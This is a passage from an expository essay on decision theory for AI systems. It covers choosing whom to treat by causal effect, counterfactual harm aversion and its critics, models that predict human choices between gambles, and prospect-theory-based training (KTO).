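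Even the doubling is a projection, and there are two reasons to expect a smaller gain. Nobody below the threshold had received the programme, so the estimates for those patients come from sicker patients with partly similar records. The researchers also calculated the number of prevented readmissions by adding up the same estimated effects they had used to choose the patients. Some of the highest estimates will be high by luck, so this total is likely to be too large. The forest did well in a calibration test, and its figure for the existing programme was close to an earlier estimate of 1,210, but neither check provides much evidence about low-risk patients. Marafino and colleagues recommend a randomised trial that compares the two ways of choosing.

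Readmissions are also an imperfect measure of what patients want. For some patients who were very ill when they went home, the programme seemed to raise the risk of readmission by up to 2.5 points. The nurses may have helped them to recognise symptoms that needed hospital care. A system that only minimised readmissions would stop calling these patients, and better causal estimates wouldn't change that, because its utility function would still leave out survival. US hospitals have an incentive to build such a system, since in 2016 they could lose up to 3% of certain payments for excess readmissions but only 0.2% for excess deaths.

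### Reminders for students

A field experiment gives firmer evidence. The non-profit ideas42 and the City University of New York sent texts and emails to randomly chosen students, reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017, among 25,167 students, the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. In 2018, different messages sent at more colleges raised the share from 38% to 50%.

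Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if only half of the students had received reminders. They tested each way of choosing that half on students whose records they had not used to fit the model, so overfitting could not inflate the results.

| How to choose half of the students | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
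| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than 33% |
| At random | 50% |
| Largest effect according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect according to a simple model of the baseline | 75% |

The students who seemed to need reminders most were the worst ones to send them to. Many of them were probably not going to apply whatever they received, and some had already left college. The reminders worked better on students who were already close to applying.

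The simple model in the last row begins with an ordinary prediction of each student's chance of applying without a reminder. It then assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds by the same number:

log odds of applying = α(x) + βT

Here α(x) comes from the prediction, T is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 for the others, and β is the only effect to estimate. If reminders multiply the odds of applying by 1.5, they raise a 50% chance to 60%, but a 5% chance to only 7.3% and a 90% chance to only 93.1%. Under this model, reminders therefore go first to students whose chance of applying is near the middle.

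Such a crude model can do at least as well as a causal forest because it is easier to estimate the chance of applying without a reminder, which takes a single average, than the effect of a reminder, which takes the difference between two. Suppose half of 100 similar students get reminders and about 40% of each half apply. The difference between the halves has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, while the forest's estimated effects in 2017 ranged only from about 0 to 15 points. If the true effects in two such groups are 4 and 8 points, the estimates will rank the groups correctly only about 61% of the time. A causal forest reduces noise by pooling many similar students, but pooling also blurs real differences between them.

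The confidence intervals for the forest (60% to 77%) and the simple model (67% to 84%) overlap, so it isn't certain which is better. In simulations by Athey and colleagues, the simple model did well when effects varied about as much as they had estimated, and the forest did best when effects varied three times as much. Halving the sample made the forest do relatively worse. A college without experimental data could also have done well by guessing that it should treat the students most likely to apply. But treating those least likely to apply seems just as natural, and only the experiment showed which guess was right.

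### When ranking by effect gains little

Risk is a good guide to whom to treat when patients at higher risk also benefit more from treatment. Marafino and colleagues give the example of liver transplants, which doctors in the US allocate with a score that predicts death within three months. The patients most likely to die without a new liver also gain the most from one, so ranking by effect would change little.

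*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares choosing people by risk with choosing them by effect in several domains. In most of them, people at high risk benefited more on average, but benefits varied a lot among people with the same risk. Choosing by effect did much better when the researchers gave the model part of the outcomes in advance, which made its estimates reliable. Real systems have to predict effects from people's characteristics, and with limited data much of this advantage can disappear. On the other hand, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a system for unemployed people in which predicted time out of work was mostly unrelated to how much they gained from the service, so predicting unemployment more accurately would not have helped.

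*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* also notes that there can be moral reasons to put people at high risk first, even if others would benefit more. Expected utility theory can accommodate this. If preventing Ana's readmission is worth eight times as much as preventing Chloe's, Ana's 2 points count for 16 and she comes before Chloe. But the designer has to state this weight openly, whereas a ranking by risk gives priority to people like Ana without anyone deciding how much they should get.

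### Not knowing which way causation runs

Without an experiment, a system may not know whether the help has any effect. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) discusses a government agency whose records show that people who attend job training are more likely to find work. Training may help people get jobs, or people with good job prospects may be more likely to sign up. Analysts usually choose the more plausible explanation and treat it as certain. Kaptein recommends weighting both explanations by their probabilities.

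Suppose the agency is 60% sure that training causes employment. An extra place is then worth 10 if the agency is right and nothing if it is wrong. If a place costs 5, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1, so the agency should add places, just as it would if it were certain. If a place costs 7, its expected value is −1, so the agency should not add places, although it would expect a profit of 3 if it considered only the likelier explanation. Averaging over both explanations changes the decision only when a place costs between 6 and 10. This agrees with Kaptein's general conclusion that averaging matters when the agency is quite unsure of the direction, the possible effects are far apart, and mistakes about the effect cause large losses.

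Kaptein also describes the method as a weighted average of the best policies under the two explanations. That works if losses grow with the square of the error, but not in this example. With a cost of 7, the best policy is to fund every place under one explanation and none under the other. Averaging these policies means funding 60% of the places, which would lose money on average, so it is better to fund none.

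The building program averaged over causal models in the same way to handle uncertainty about whether its pipes reached the room. An agency can also use the calculation to value an experiment. If each place costs 7, an agency that knew whether training worked would add places only if it did, gaining an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per place, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for a conclusive trial. The main limitation is that Kaptein's analysis allows only two variables, one of which must cause the other. It therefore excludes what may be the most likely explanation in practice, that motivation leads people both to attend training and to find work.

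### Two treatments with the same survival rate

So far, the probabilities have come from causal knowledge, and the utility has depended only on the outcome. Some people also care about what caused the outcome. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients, while the other half recover. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%.

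Both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8 if survival is worth 1 and death 0. But suppose treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it and patients who would not. Of all patients treated, it then kills 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% who would otherwise have lived, and saves 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% who would otherwise have died. Treatment 1 saves only 30% but kills nobody. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 in such cases, and a utility that depends on survival alone can't represent that preference.

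Their definition of harm follows a common view in philosophy, that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. It compares an action a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment:

h(a, x, y) = the sum over all outcomes y* of P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here x is the context, y is what actually happened and y* is what might have happened under the default. The "max" means that only cases in which the default would have been better count as harm. A patient who dies after treatment 2 would have had a 0.5 chance of surviving without it, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients given treatment 2 die, its expected harm is 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway.

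An agent that wants to avoid harm can subtract it from the utility:

V = U − λh

where λ is its harm aversion. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any λ above 0 favours treatment 1. If a better version of treatment 2 cured 85% and killed 15%, its expected harm would be 0.075, and an agent would prefer it to treatment 1 if λ were below 2/3.

The ranking of the treatments depends on the default. If treatment 2 is the standard treatment and its deaths are a matter of chance, then 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of patients would survive it but die under treatment 1. Measured from this default, treatment 1 is harmful, and any λ above 0 favours treatment 2. Someone has to choose the default, and if a hospital uses its current practice, its system will be biased against changing that practice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition. As Richens and colleagues describe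 it, in simple cases an action is harmful only if it leaves someone below a set level of well-being and every alternative would have been better for them.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. A common rule is to maximise the average return minus the variance times a constant. Whatever the constant, an assistant that follows this rule never makes the trade, although the trade can't leave Alice worse off. If the constant is 0.002, the trade scores 90, but multiplying the investment by 2.5 scores 125. If it is 0.004, the trade scores 70 and cancelling scores 80.

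A harm-averse assistant that takes Alice's original investment as the default correctly treats the trade as harmless. But if it values every dollar equally, it makes the trade only when λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, because the average gain outweighs the expected harm. Alice would probably want her assistant to avoid risk as well as harm.

### A theorem about changed conditions

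A designer might try to avoid counterfactuals by giving deaths after treatment 2 a larger penalty than deaths after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the context, the action and the actual outcome. This penalty is factual, as are ordinary rewards and ratings from human reviewers.

An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Under their theorem, for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise makes the objective recommend a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains under the new conditions. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, and a user whose preferences depend enough on outcomes.

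For example, suppose a new manufacturing process makes treatment 2 harmless to the patients it doesn't cure, and contamination makes treatment 1 lethal to some of its patients, so that the two swap roles. Both still have a survival rate of 80%, so retraining on survival data changes nothing. The designer's penalty still applies to treatment 2, so the agent chooses treatment 1, which now kills people who would have lived without it. An agent that maximises V would switch to treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that when λ is above 0, no choice that maximises V is strictly harmful.

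However, that agent must have the correct causal model after the change. The survival data are the same before and after, so it also can't learn from them that the treatments have swapped roles. Someone has to tell it, or it needs other evidence, such as causes of death. The theorem shows that a damaging change exists for every factual objective, but it doesn't show that such changes are common.

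Richens and colleagues applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average benefit by only 2%. However, the harm figure depends on how the model links a patient's response at one dose to the same patient's condition without the drug, and no trial measures both.

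### What trials can't show

The same problem arises with the two treatments. In a trial of either one, 80% of patients would survive with treatment and 50% without it. The share of patients killed by the treatment who would otherwise have lived could be anything from 0, if everyone who dies after treatment would have died anyway, to 20%, if they would all have recovered without it. A cautious system could assume the worst case for each treatment, but it would then give both the same score.

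Doctors might learn more by recording causes of death. A standard utility function could then assign a lower value to a death from the drug than to a death from the disease, which would favour treatment 1. This function isn't quite the same as a measure of counterfactual harm, since it also penalises drug deaths among patients whom the disease would have killed.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that an analysis based only on what experiments can reveal always agrees with a counterfactual analysis about whether a treatment is harmful. For the two treatments, it is hard to see how the analyses could agree unless the experiment recorded more than survival.

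### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) object in *Russian roulette* that avoiding harm can lead to absurd choices. In their example, someone must spin and fire one of two guns, each loaded with a single bullet. The default gun has six chambers and the other has seven. Switching cuts the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7, so everyone should switch.

Suppose a decision rule gives a life saved by the switch a value of 0.5 and a life lost through it a value of −1. If the two spins are independent, the chance that the switch saves the player is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, and the chance that it kills them is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The value of switching is

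0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so the rule recommends keeping the more dangerous gun. Richens and colleagues' formula has the same problem. Switching raises the chance of survival by 1/42 and has an expected harm of 5/42, so an agent with λ above 0.2 refuses to switch.

The result also depends on how the outcome of the actual spin relates to the outcome the other gun would have given. Suppose one random number decides both spins, so that everyone the seven-chamber gun would kill would also have died with the other gun. Switching to the seven-chamber gun then kills nobody who would have lived, and the rule recommends it. Each gun's chance of killing the player is the same as before, so it seems strange that the link between the spins should matter to the player.

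Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest working out each option's chance of survival before comparing the options. The switch then raises every player's chance from 5/6 to 6/7, so its value is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84 and the rule recommends it. They contrast this with a snakebite for which the current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have one genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the 1/7 who have another, independent condition. The numbers are the same, but particular people would live with the old antidote and die with the new one. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that someone might have a reason to keep the old antidote in this case. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) supports part of this approach by arguing that a theory of counterfactuals need not assume that everything is determined in advance.

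### Treatments that beat each other in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different objection. They describe three imaginary options for patients with latent tuberculosis, and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
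| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

A doctor starts with no treatment and switches to a new option if it would help at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics would be better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so the doctor switches. Weak antibiotics would be better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3, so the doctor switches again. Each switch seemed to avoid harm, but the doctor has ended up with the option that looks worst compared with no treatment, since no treatment would be better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients.

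This circle arises because the doctor counts how many patients do better or worse and ignores how much. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities, which can't produce a circle. If the ranks are the utilities, all three options average 3.5. Richens and colleagues' harm-averse agent also avoids the circle, even if its default is always the current treatment. It switches only when the expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times the expected harm, so every switch raises expected utility and it can never return to where it started. With the ranks as utilities, it would never switch.

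### Expected utility over richer outcomes

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply to both objections and to the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who had called the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They redefine an outcome as a list of the action, its result and the results every other action would have had. "Died after treatment, would have lived without it" and "died after treatment, would have died anyway" are then different outcomes, and a utility function can assign them different values.

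They prove that preferences over lotteries of these richer outcomes satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of a counterfactual utility. So an agent that maximises this value is still maximising expected utility, and it can be perfectly consistent. The counterfactual utility reduces to a standard one if we add a further axiom, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries that involve the same action for the same kind of patient and give the same chances of each actual result, whatever would have happened otherwise. A doctor rejects this axiom if they prefer treatment 1 only because treatment 2 kills people who would otherwise have lived.

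On this view, the rule in the roulette example is consistent but unsuitable for roulette. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release people before trial, after which 5/6 avoid rearrest, or set cash bail, after which 6/7 do. If the two results are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. The judge might reasonably put more weight on the second group and so choose release. But a standard utility can also recommend release, if it counts the burden of bail as worse than a rearrest rate that is 1/42 higher. The example shows that choosing the option with the worse average result can be reasonable, but not that this requires a counterfactual utility.

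They also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution as ambiguous. We can write the rule "half a point for a life saved, minus one for a life lost" as 0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁), where y₀ is the outcome with the old gun and y₁ the outcome with the new one (1 for survival, 0 for death). With survival chances of 5/6 and 6/7, this gives −1/21 again. To get 1/84, we have to write the rule as a comparison of the two chances. When everyone has the same chances, that comparison always favours the option with the higher survival rate, just as a standard utility would.

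For the tuberculosis example, Koch and colleagues recommend a single utility that compares all three options at once. This prevents a circular ranking, but the choice can then depend on a treatment that the doctor won't use. Suppose each option scores a point for every alternative that it would have beaten for a given patient. If the results are independent, no treatment averages 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89, so the doctor gives no treatment and one patient in six dies. If weak antibiotics didn't exist, the doctor would give strong ones.

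Expected utility theory can also accommodate the Allais choices if outcomes include regret about what the other lottery would have paid. Koch and colleagues use one such formula to reproduce a version in which most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. At the parameter value they use as a minimum, getting nothing and missing $4,000 causes about twenty times as much regret as getting nothing and missing $3,000. This flexibility makes the theory harder to test as a description of people, as do other redescriptions of the Allais outcomes.

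For a designer, the main difficulty is calculating the expected utility. Koch and Imai had already proved that trial data are enough to calculate it in every population only if the utility is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms for each possible result. Counterfactual harm isn't additive, because it depends on whether the same patient would live without treatment and die with it. With only two options, every additive utility ranks them as some standard utility does. So a doctor choosing between one treatment and none must either use a utility equivalent to a standard one or make assumptions about harm that a trial can't test. With three or more options, additive utilities can express some preferences that standard ones can't, such as valuing an option more if a rejected alternative would have failed.

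Systems can do more about harm when they can identify the affected group from data. Gelman and Mikhaeil give the example of headache patients, some of whom have migraines. Suppose a new drug raises the chance of relief by 20 percentage points for half of patients and lowers it by 12 for the other half. The average effect is a gain of 4 points. But if losses count twice as much as gains, the result is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 2 × 12 = −2, so under the rule everyone keeps the old drug. If a test can tell the groups apart, each group can have the drug that works better for it. The harm here is a negative conditional average treatment effect, which a randomised trial can estimate.

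But noisy estimates are a problem here too. The student reminders in 2017 had an average effect of 6.4 points, and an estimate from 100 students has a standard error of about 10 points. Even if the reminders helped every group of 100 by the average amount, about a quarter of the groups would seem to have been harmed. A harm-averse system that relied on these estimates would withhold reminders from students they would have helped.

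## Predicting human choices between gambles and training on a prospect-theory loss

An AI system that counts losses twice as heavily as gains serves its users only if they weigh losses that way too. To find out, its designers need a model of how people choose. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) argues that engineers should judge such a model mainly by how accurately it predicts decisions and whether it still works in new settings. A forward model predicts what someone with known preferences will choose, and an inverse model works back from choices to preferences. An assistant needs both because it has to infer its user's preferences from choices that include mistakes.

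### The choices13k dataset

Researchers have mostly tested these models on choices between gambles. In an example reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), machine A has a 95% chance of paying $26 and a 5% chance of costing the participant $1. Machine B has a 95% chance of paying $21 and a 5% chance of paying $23. Participants pick a machine and receive a tenth of the payoff as a bonus, or no bonus if the payoff is negative.

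The question comes from choices13k, the largest public dataset of human choices between gambles when it appeared. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes how the dataset's creators drew 13,006 problems at random from a large computer-generated set and collected 242,879 judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 16 people answered each problem.

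Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 of the problems to compare theories. Instead of choosing a formula for the utility curve, they let a neural network learn the curve that best fitted the data. The rest of the expected utility model stayed fixed, and the predicted share of people choosing A was

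P(A) = exp(ηV(A)) / [exp(ηV(A)) + exp(ηV(B))]

Here V is a gamble's expected utility, and η measures how consistently people choose the gamble with the higher V. If utility equals money, machine A is worth 24.65 and machine B 21.10. With η = 0.3, the model predicts that 74% of people will choose A.

Peterson and colleagues then relaxed the constraints on the networks and tested each model on problems left out of its training data. Accuracy here is the share of problems for which the model correctly predicts the gamble most people choose.

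| Model | What it learns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | A utility curve and a probability weighting curve | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each type, and when to use them | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any pattern in the two gambles | 84.81% |

By this measure, prospect theory is less than a percentage point better than expected utility, and the unconstrained network adds only another 2.5 points. The differences are clearer when the models predict how many people choose each gamble. On that task, the biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered, which neither theory allows. None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory.

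The mixture of theories predicts choices almost as well as the unconstrained network and is much easier to understand. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss averse. It also has two probability-weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that inflates small ones. How much the model uses each curve depends on both gambles, mainly on their largest and smallest payoffs and how widely the payoffs vary. On this account, people are loss averse in some problems and not in others, so an assistant can't rely on a single loss-aversion coefficient even for an average user.

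Drawing conclusions about real losses from this dataset is risky because, under the payment rule, payoffs of −$5 and −$50 both give a bonus of zero. A worker who thought only about the bonus would treat them as identical. The dataset is therefore better evidence about how people respond to negative numbers on a screen than about how they behave when their savings are at stake.

A short formula can match a network's version of prospect theory. An automatic search for simple equations in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory from choices13k. The rediscovered prospect theory was 82.4% accurate. The best equation kept prospect theory's curves but based the final choice on each gamble's advantage over the other.

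### Why the models transferred poorly

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks trained on choices13k could predict choices in a laboratory. Their main laboratory dataset came from a 2015 competition in which 446 people in Israel answered 150 problems. It was too small to train a network by itself, so they first trained one on artificial choices generated by a psychological model. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in the predicted share of people choosing a gamble.

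| Network | Error on laboratory choices | Error on choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 7 points | 17 points |
| Trained on choices13k | 14 points | 11 points |
| Trained on laboratory choices, with added noise | 12 points | 12 points |

Each network predicted choices much less accurately on the dataset it wasn't trained on, although the choices13k network was trained on far more problems. Laboratory participants and online workers differed most when one gamble was clearly better. For example, suppose gamble A pays $12, $14 or $96 with chances of 5%, 5% and 90%, and gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with chances of 10%, 5% and 85%. A stochastically dominates B, because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount. In such problems, between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants usually chose the better gamble, compared with between 62% and 97% of online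 workers.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that many online workers were choosing carelessly. They adjusted the laboratory network by assuming that 27.6% of workers guessed at random, while the rest chose as laboratory participants did but less consistently. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose the better gamble, the adjusted model lowers this to 86% for the workers who aren't guessing. Adding the guessers gives 0.724 × 86% + 0.276 × 50%, or about 76%. The adjustment has only two parameters but closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and the one trained on choices13k.

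The good fit doesn't prove that a quarter of the workers guessed, since online workers might differ from students in other ways. But noise explains why the differences were largest when one gamble was clearly better. It would also badly distort the preferences an inverse model infers from these choices. An assistant that ignored the noise would conclude that many people don't mind getting the worse of two gambles, when they may just have been clicking quickly.

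### Generating new violations of expected utility

Allais found his pair of choices by thinking about the theory. Economists have since automated the search by training a small neural network on choices13k, then looking for sets of gambles where no increasing utility function fits its predicted choices. One procedure repeatedly changes the gambles to make the best-fitting utility function fail, while another gradually alters existing problems until the predictions conflict.

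For gambles with two payoffs, they generated 881 violations. In 753 of these, the network predicted that most people would choose a dominated gamble, so noise in the data may explain many of them. The other 128 were reversals across two problems, including variants of the choices between $3,000 and $4,000 that Koch and colleagues reproduced using regret.

Gambles with three payoffs produced stranger cases:

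| Problem | Riskier gamble | Safer gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.30 (15%), $6.17 (61%), $8.51 (24%) | $4.63 for certain |
| 2 | $4.30 (36%), $6.17 (36%), $8.51 (28%) | $4.63 (30%), $5.04 (67%), $5.81 (3%) |

The network predicts that most people will choose the safer gamble in problem 1 and the riskier one in problem 2. To see why no utility function allows this, set u(4.30) to 0. The first choice requires

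u(4.63) ≥ 0.61u(6.17) + 0.24u(8.51).

Since u(4.63) is less than u(6.17), u(8.51) must be less than 0.39/0.24, or 1.625, times u(6.17). The safer gamble in problem 2 never pays less than $4.63, so choosing the riskier one requires

0.36u(6.17) + 0.28u(8.51) ≥ u(4.63).

Combining the two inequalities gives 0.04u(8.51) ≥ 0.25u(6.17), so u(8.51) must be at least 6.25 times u(6.17), which contradicts the earlier limit.

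The economists then tested 60 of the generated violations on 1,047 people, with real payments and attention checks. They left out violations that consisted only of choosing a dominated gamble. People's choices violated expected utility 8.5% to 12.7% of the time in the three types of two-payoff problem, and 7.2% of the time in the three-payoff problems. For comparison, about 16% of choices in experiments with real money show the Allais pattern.

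These rates are statistically significant for most of the 60 cases, but modest amounts of random error could also produce them: in the typical case of each type, people would have to choose the wrong gamble between 4.5% and 13.7% of the time. The search found problems where expected utility's predictions are wrong on average, but most people's answers to any one problem still fit the theory.

### Combining behavioural theory with machine learning

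A designer could also use a behavioural model other than prospect theory, such as BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). BEAST assumes that people combine a gamble's expected value with a few outcomes that they imagine. As *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) explains, each simulated person imagines up to three outcomes in one of four ways: drawing them according to the stated odds, treating all outcomes as equally likely, considering only whether they would win or lose, or focusing on the worst case. The model then adds random noise.

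These methods can disagree. In the example from choices13k, machine A has the higher expected value and would pay more than machine B 95% of the time. But B has the better worst outcome, never loses money, and would have the higher average if all outcomes were equally likely ($22 against $12.50). BEAST therefore allows for people choosing B without assuming they have a special utility curve.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict choices in 60 new problems after training on 210. The competition scored models by the equivalent number of observations, where a score of 20 means a model predicts the next person's choice about as well as the average choice of 20 other people would.

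The winning entry, a machine-learning algorithm that used BEAST's predictions and 13 features based on the ideas behind BEAST, scored 23.7. A purely behavioural model came second with 22.7, and the only entry without behavioural theory came sixteenth of twenty with 15.2. In a separate comparison on problems with stated odds and no feedback, BEAST scored 15.2 and the better version of prospect theory scored 7.2, although prospect theory was designed for this kind of choice.

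More data can change which model predicts best. Peterson and colleagues found that their unconstrained network beat BEAST on choices13k. But *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hybrid that won the competition, now called BEAST-GB, predicts better than dozens of behavioural models and better than neural networks trained on large datasets. It also predicts well in experimental settings it was not trained on, where the networks tested by Thomas and colleagues had trouble.

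How well a model predicts also depends on the problems used to test it. Prospect theory does well on problems researchers carefully constructed, while BEAST matches or beats it on randomly selected problems and new people. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* suggests that academic incentives can keep researchers using familiar assumptions for decades, even when others would predict better, and gives prospect theory's dominance as an example. An AI company has less reason to keep using a familiar theory, but it needs to test its model on decisions like the ones its customers make.

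### Centaur and the limits of prediction

All of these models predict little besides choices between gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a more general model called Centaur. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on text versions of 160 psychological experiments, which included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

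Centaur gave a typical probability of 64% to the choices of participants who were not in its training data, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models, including prospect theory, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.) Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. In a new task with three slot machines, it gave people's choices a typical probability of 66%, while the specialised model gave them 38%, not far above chance.

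Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the inference that a model shares people's mental processes because it reproduces their behaviour. Moscati made a similar point about prospect theory. For an assistant, the immediate problem is that even a perfect prediction that someone will skip their pension payment doesn't show whether they want to skip it.

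A theory with separate terms for preferences and mistakes could help, but it may be hard to extract one from an accurate predictor, because good predictions can be much easier to get than a simple explanation. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of predicting whether someone will buy a car from a list of features. A simple checklist would count certain features equally and predict a purchase if enough of them are present. Finding a checklist that fits the data is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. But if each feature may have any weight, an efficient algorithm can find a rule that predicts just as well.

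Differences between people also limit how well models can predict choices. Nagata (2025), in *On the Comparative Performance of Machine Learning and Economic Models*, used data on the sure amounts that 2,939 students from 30 countries considered as good as each of 28 gambles. The best machine-learning models had a mean squared error 25% lower than a model that predicted each gamble's expected value. Prospect theory achieved 78% of that reduction, or 84% when neural networks determined its curves. This is a good result for prospect theory, because with only 28 gambles the best models could roughly memorise the average answer to each.

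Most of the remaining error came from students who gave different answers to the same gamble, and predictions improved significantly when Nagata gave a model the identity of the student answering. This helps explain an apparent conflict between studies. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) notes that, in earlier work on such sure amounts, prospect theory's error could be reduced by only about 5%, whereas new models of choices had cut it by nearly half. The new models predict averages across people, which removes much of the variation between individuals. An assistant with a single user can't average in this way, so it may gain more from a few dozen of that user's choices than from a better theory of the average person.

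### Learning the odds from experience

The people in these experiments usually read the odds before choosing. Outside the laboratory, people often have to learn the odds from experience. Those who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, as prospect theory predicts, but those who learn from experience tend to choose as if they gave rare events too little. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

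Suppose a computer has a 1% chance of disk failure each month, a failure costs its owner $100, and a backup service costs $2 a month. The expected loss without the service is $1 a month. At Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, a 1% chance of a loss has a weight of about 4%, so the risk has a value of −5.1 and the fee −4.1. Prospect theory therefore predicts that someone who reads the odds will pay for the service. But after four years, 62% of owners will never have had a disk fail, since 0.99⁴⁸ = 0.62. An owner who has had no failures and relies on that experience might refuse the service even at 50 cents a month, half the expected loss.

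Limited experience is only part of the explanation. Plonsky and colleagues point out that feedback strongly affects choices even when people have read the exact odds and the feedback adds no information. People may not fully understand or believe the odds, or they may regret not choosing the option that would have paid more last time. BEAST came out of research on feedback, which may be why it predicts repeated choices well.

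The gap means that a backup assistant's customer could overpay after seeing a warning, then neglect the risk a year later. Neither choice clearly shows how much the customer dislikes risk. If the assistant knows the failure rate, it can use it to calculate expected utility, but it still has to learn the customer's utility function from choices that depend on how the customer learned the odds.

Some options are described without numbers, as when a leaflet calls a side effect "uncommon". *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studies 1,000 such choices, each made by an average of 31 people. A language model wrote the descriptions by rewording numerical gambles without stating their payoffs or probabilities. Expected utility and prospect theory can't predict these choices until someone assigns numbers to the words.

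### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Prospect theory has also shaped how developers train language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give replies that people prefer. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of replies in which someone has marked the better one. *KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single replies labelled "good" or "bad", for example by a user's thumbs up or thumbs down.

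KTO starts by measuring how much training has changed the probability of a reply y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original. If training has made the reply more likely, r is positive. The value of a reply is then

v(x, y) = λ_D σ(β(r(x, y) − z₀)) for a good reply, and

v(x, y) = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r(x, y))) for a bad one.

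The terms work as follows:

- z₀ is the reference point. It measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the original, as the average of r over the replies the model now gives.
- σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It plays the part of prospect theory's value function and flattens out for large gains and losses.
- β controls how quickly the curve flattens.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) replies.

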